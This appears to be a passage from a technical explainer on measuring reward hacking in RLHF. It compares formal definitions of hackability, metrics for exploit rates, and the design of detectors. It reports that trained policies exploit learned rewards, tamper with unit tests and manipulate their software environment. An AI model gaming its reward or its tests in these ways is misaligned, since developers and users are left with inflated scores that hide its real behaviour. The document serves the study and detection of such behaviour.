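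Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are possible, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy identically. For responses to a single prompt, a useful proxy would have to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any learned reward model is unlikely to meet this condition, so the definition can't separate good reward models from bad ones.

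The definition of hackability is more useful for a limited set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. The saved checkpoints of a training run form such a set. If the gold reward falls between two checkpoints while the proxy reward rises, the two rewards are hackable. If no pair of checkpoints shows this, the rewards have been shown to be unhackable only for the checkpoints on the curve.

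Skalse and colleagues consider their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest softer versions. One excludes pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by less than a threshold ε. Another counts how many pairs the proxy puts in the wrong order, which requires an assumption about which policies training is likely to reach. The three legal checkpoints form three pairs, and the proxy puts all three in the wrong order. Setting ε to 10 percentage points excludes one of these pairs and leaves two.

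Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first be a reasonable target, which means that it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. It is then hackable if

J(π*) < J(π_ref),

where J is the average true reward and π* is the policy that maximizes the proxy. Optimizing the proxy to the limit would thus leave the developer worse off than not training at all.

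The five-response example meets both conditions. The correlation under the reference policy is 0.93, but the policy that maximizes the proxy gets a true reward of 0.10, down from 0.31. By the slope formula above, a positive correlation means the gold reward rises at the start of KL-penalized optimization. The definition therefore describes a gold curve that rises at first and ends below its starting point.

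This definition sets a much later threshold than overoptimization does. Under the fitted formula for reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to its starting value only when the KL is 7.4 times its value at the peak. The definition also excludes proxies that were poor from the outset. The legal proxy may be one of these, since its correlation with correctness was close to zero throughout training. Sahoo and Shenk found that even before training, responses that scored higher on a related measure of surface features were slightly less likely to be correct.

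To apply Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a developer can estimate the correlation between the proxy and true rewards by scoring a sample of the reference policy's responses with both. Finding the policy that maximizes the proxy isn't feasible for a language model, so the developer has to use the policy at the end of a long training run instead, and a longer run might have ended with a lower true reward. Both definitions also take the true reward as given, so they don't help a developer find a gold standard.

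### One number or several

Some recent work counts failures instead of averaging scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of responses that exploit the reward, first among all samples and then among only those where training raised the proxy reward above the starting model's. In several settings the share was higher in the second group, so the rise in proxy reward came disproportionately from exploits. This share has the same range for every task. But measuring it requires judging each response reliably, and it counts a harmless formatting trick the same as dangerous advice.

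*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that exploiting a learned reward, tampering with tests, manipulating the software environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures "should not be pooled into one rate". It asks researchers to report how they decided what counts as an exploit, how many independent runs they made and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. On one benchmark it cites, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a variant with further reinforcement learning. The second rate is about 23 times the first, which sounds dramatic, and the survey asks researchers to report the absolute rates alongside the ratio.

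The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a set of measures for RLHF: reward-model score, KL, human win rate, length-corrected win rate, the rate of safety violations, calibration error and performance on adversarial prompts. Several of these cover failures that a gold curve misses, but none addresses disagreement between people or loss of diversity.

Wang and colleagues doubt that any standard benchmark for detecting reward hacking would last. A bias towards longer responses shows up inside the reward model, while tampering with a unit test shows up only in a sequence of actions, so the same detector is unlikely to catch both. Developers would also tune their detectors to any fixed collection of known exploits and miss new ones. Wang and colleagues recommend training "hacker models" to keep producing new exploits for testing the detectors.

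A gold curve can become a target in the same way, even if the policy never trains on it. A developer who checks a run every 20 steps for 600 steps and keeps the checkpoint with the highest gold score chooses the best of 30. If all 30 were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the chosen checkpoint's score would be about two points too high. Scoring that checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes this inflation, but any bias in the gold judge would remain unless the developer also changed the judge.
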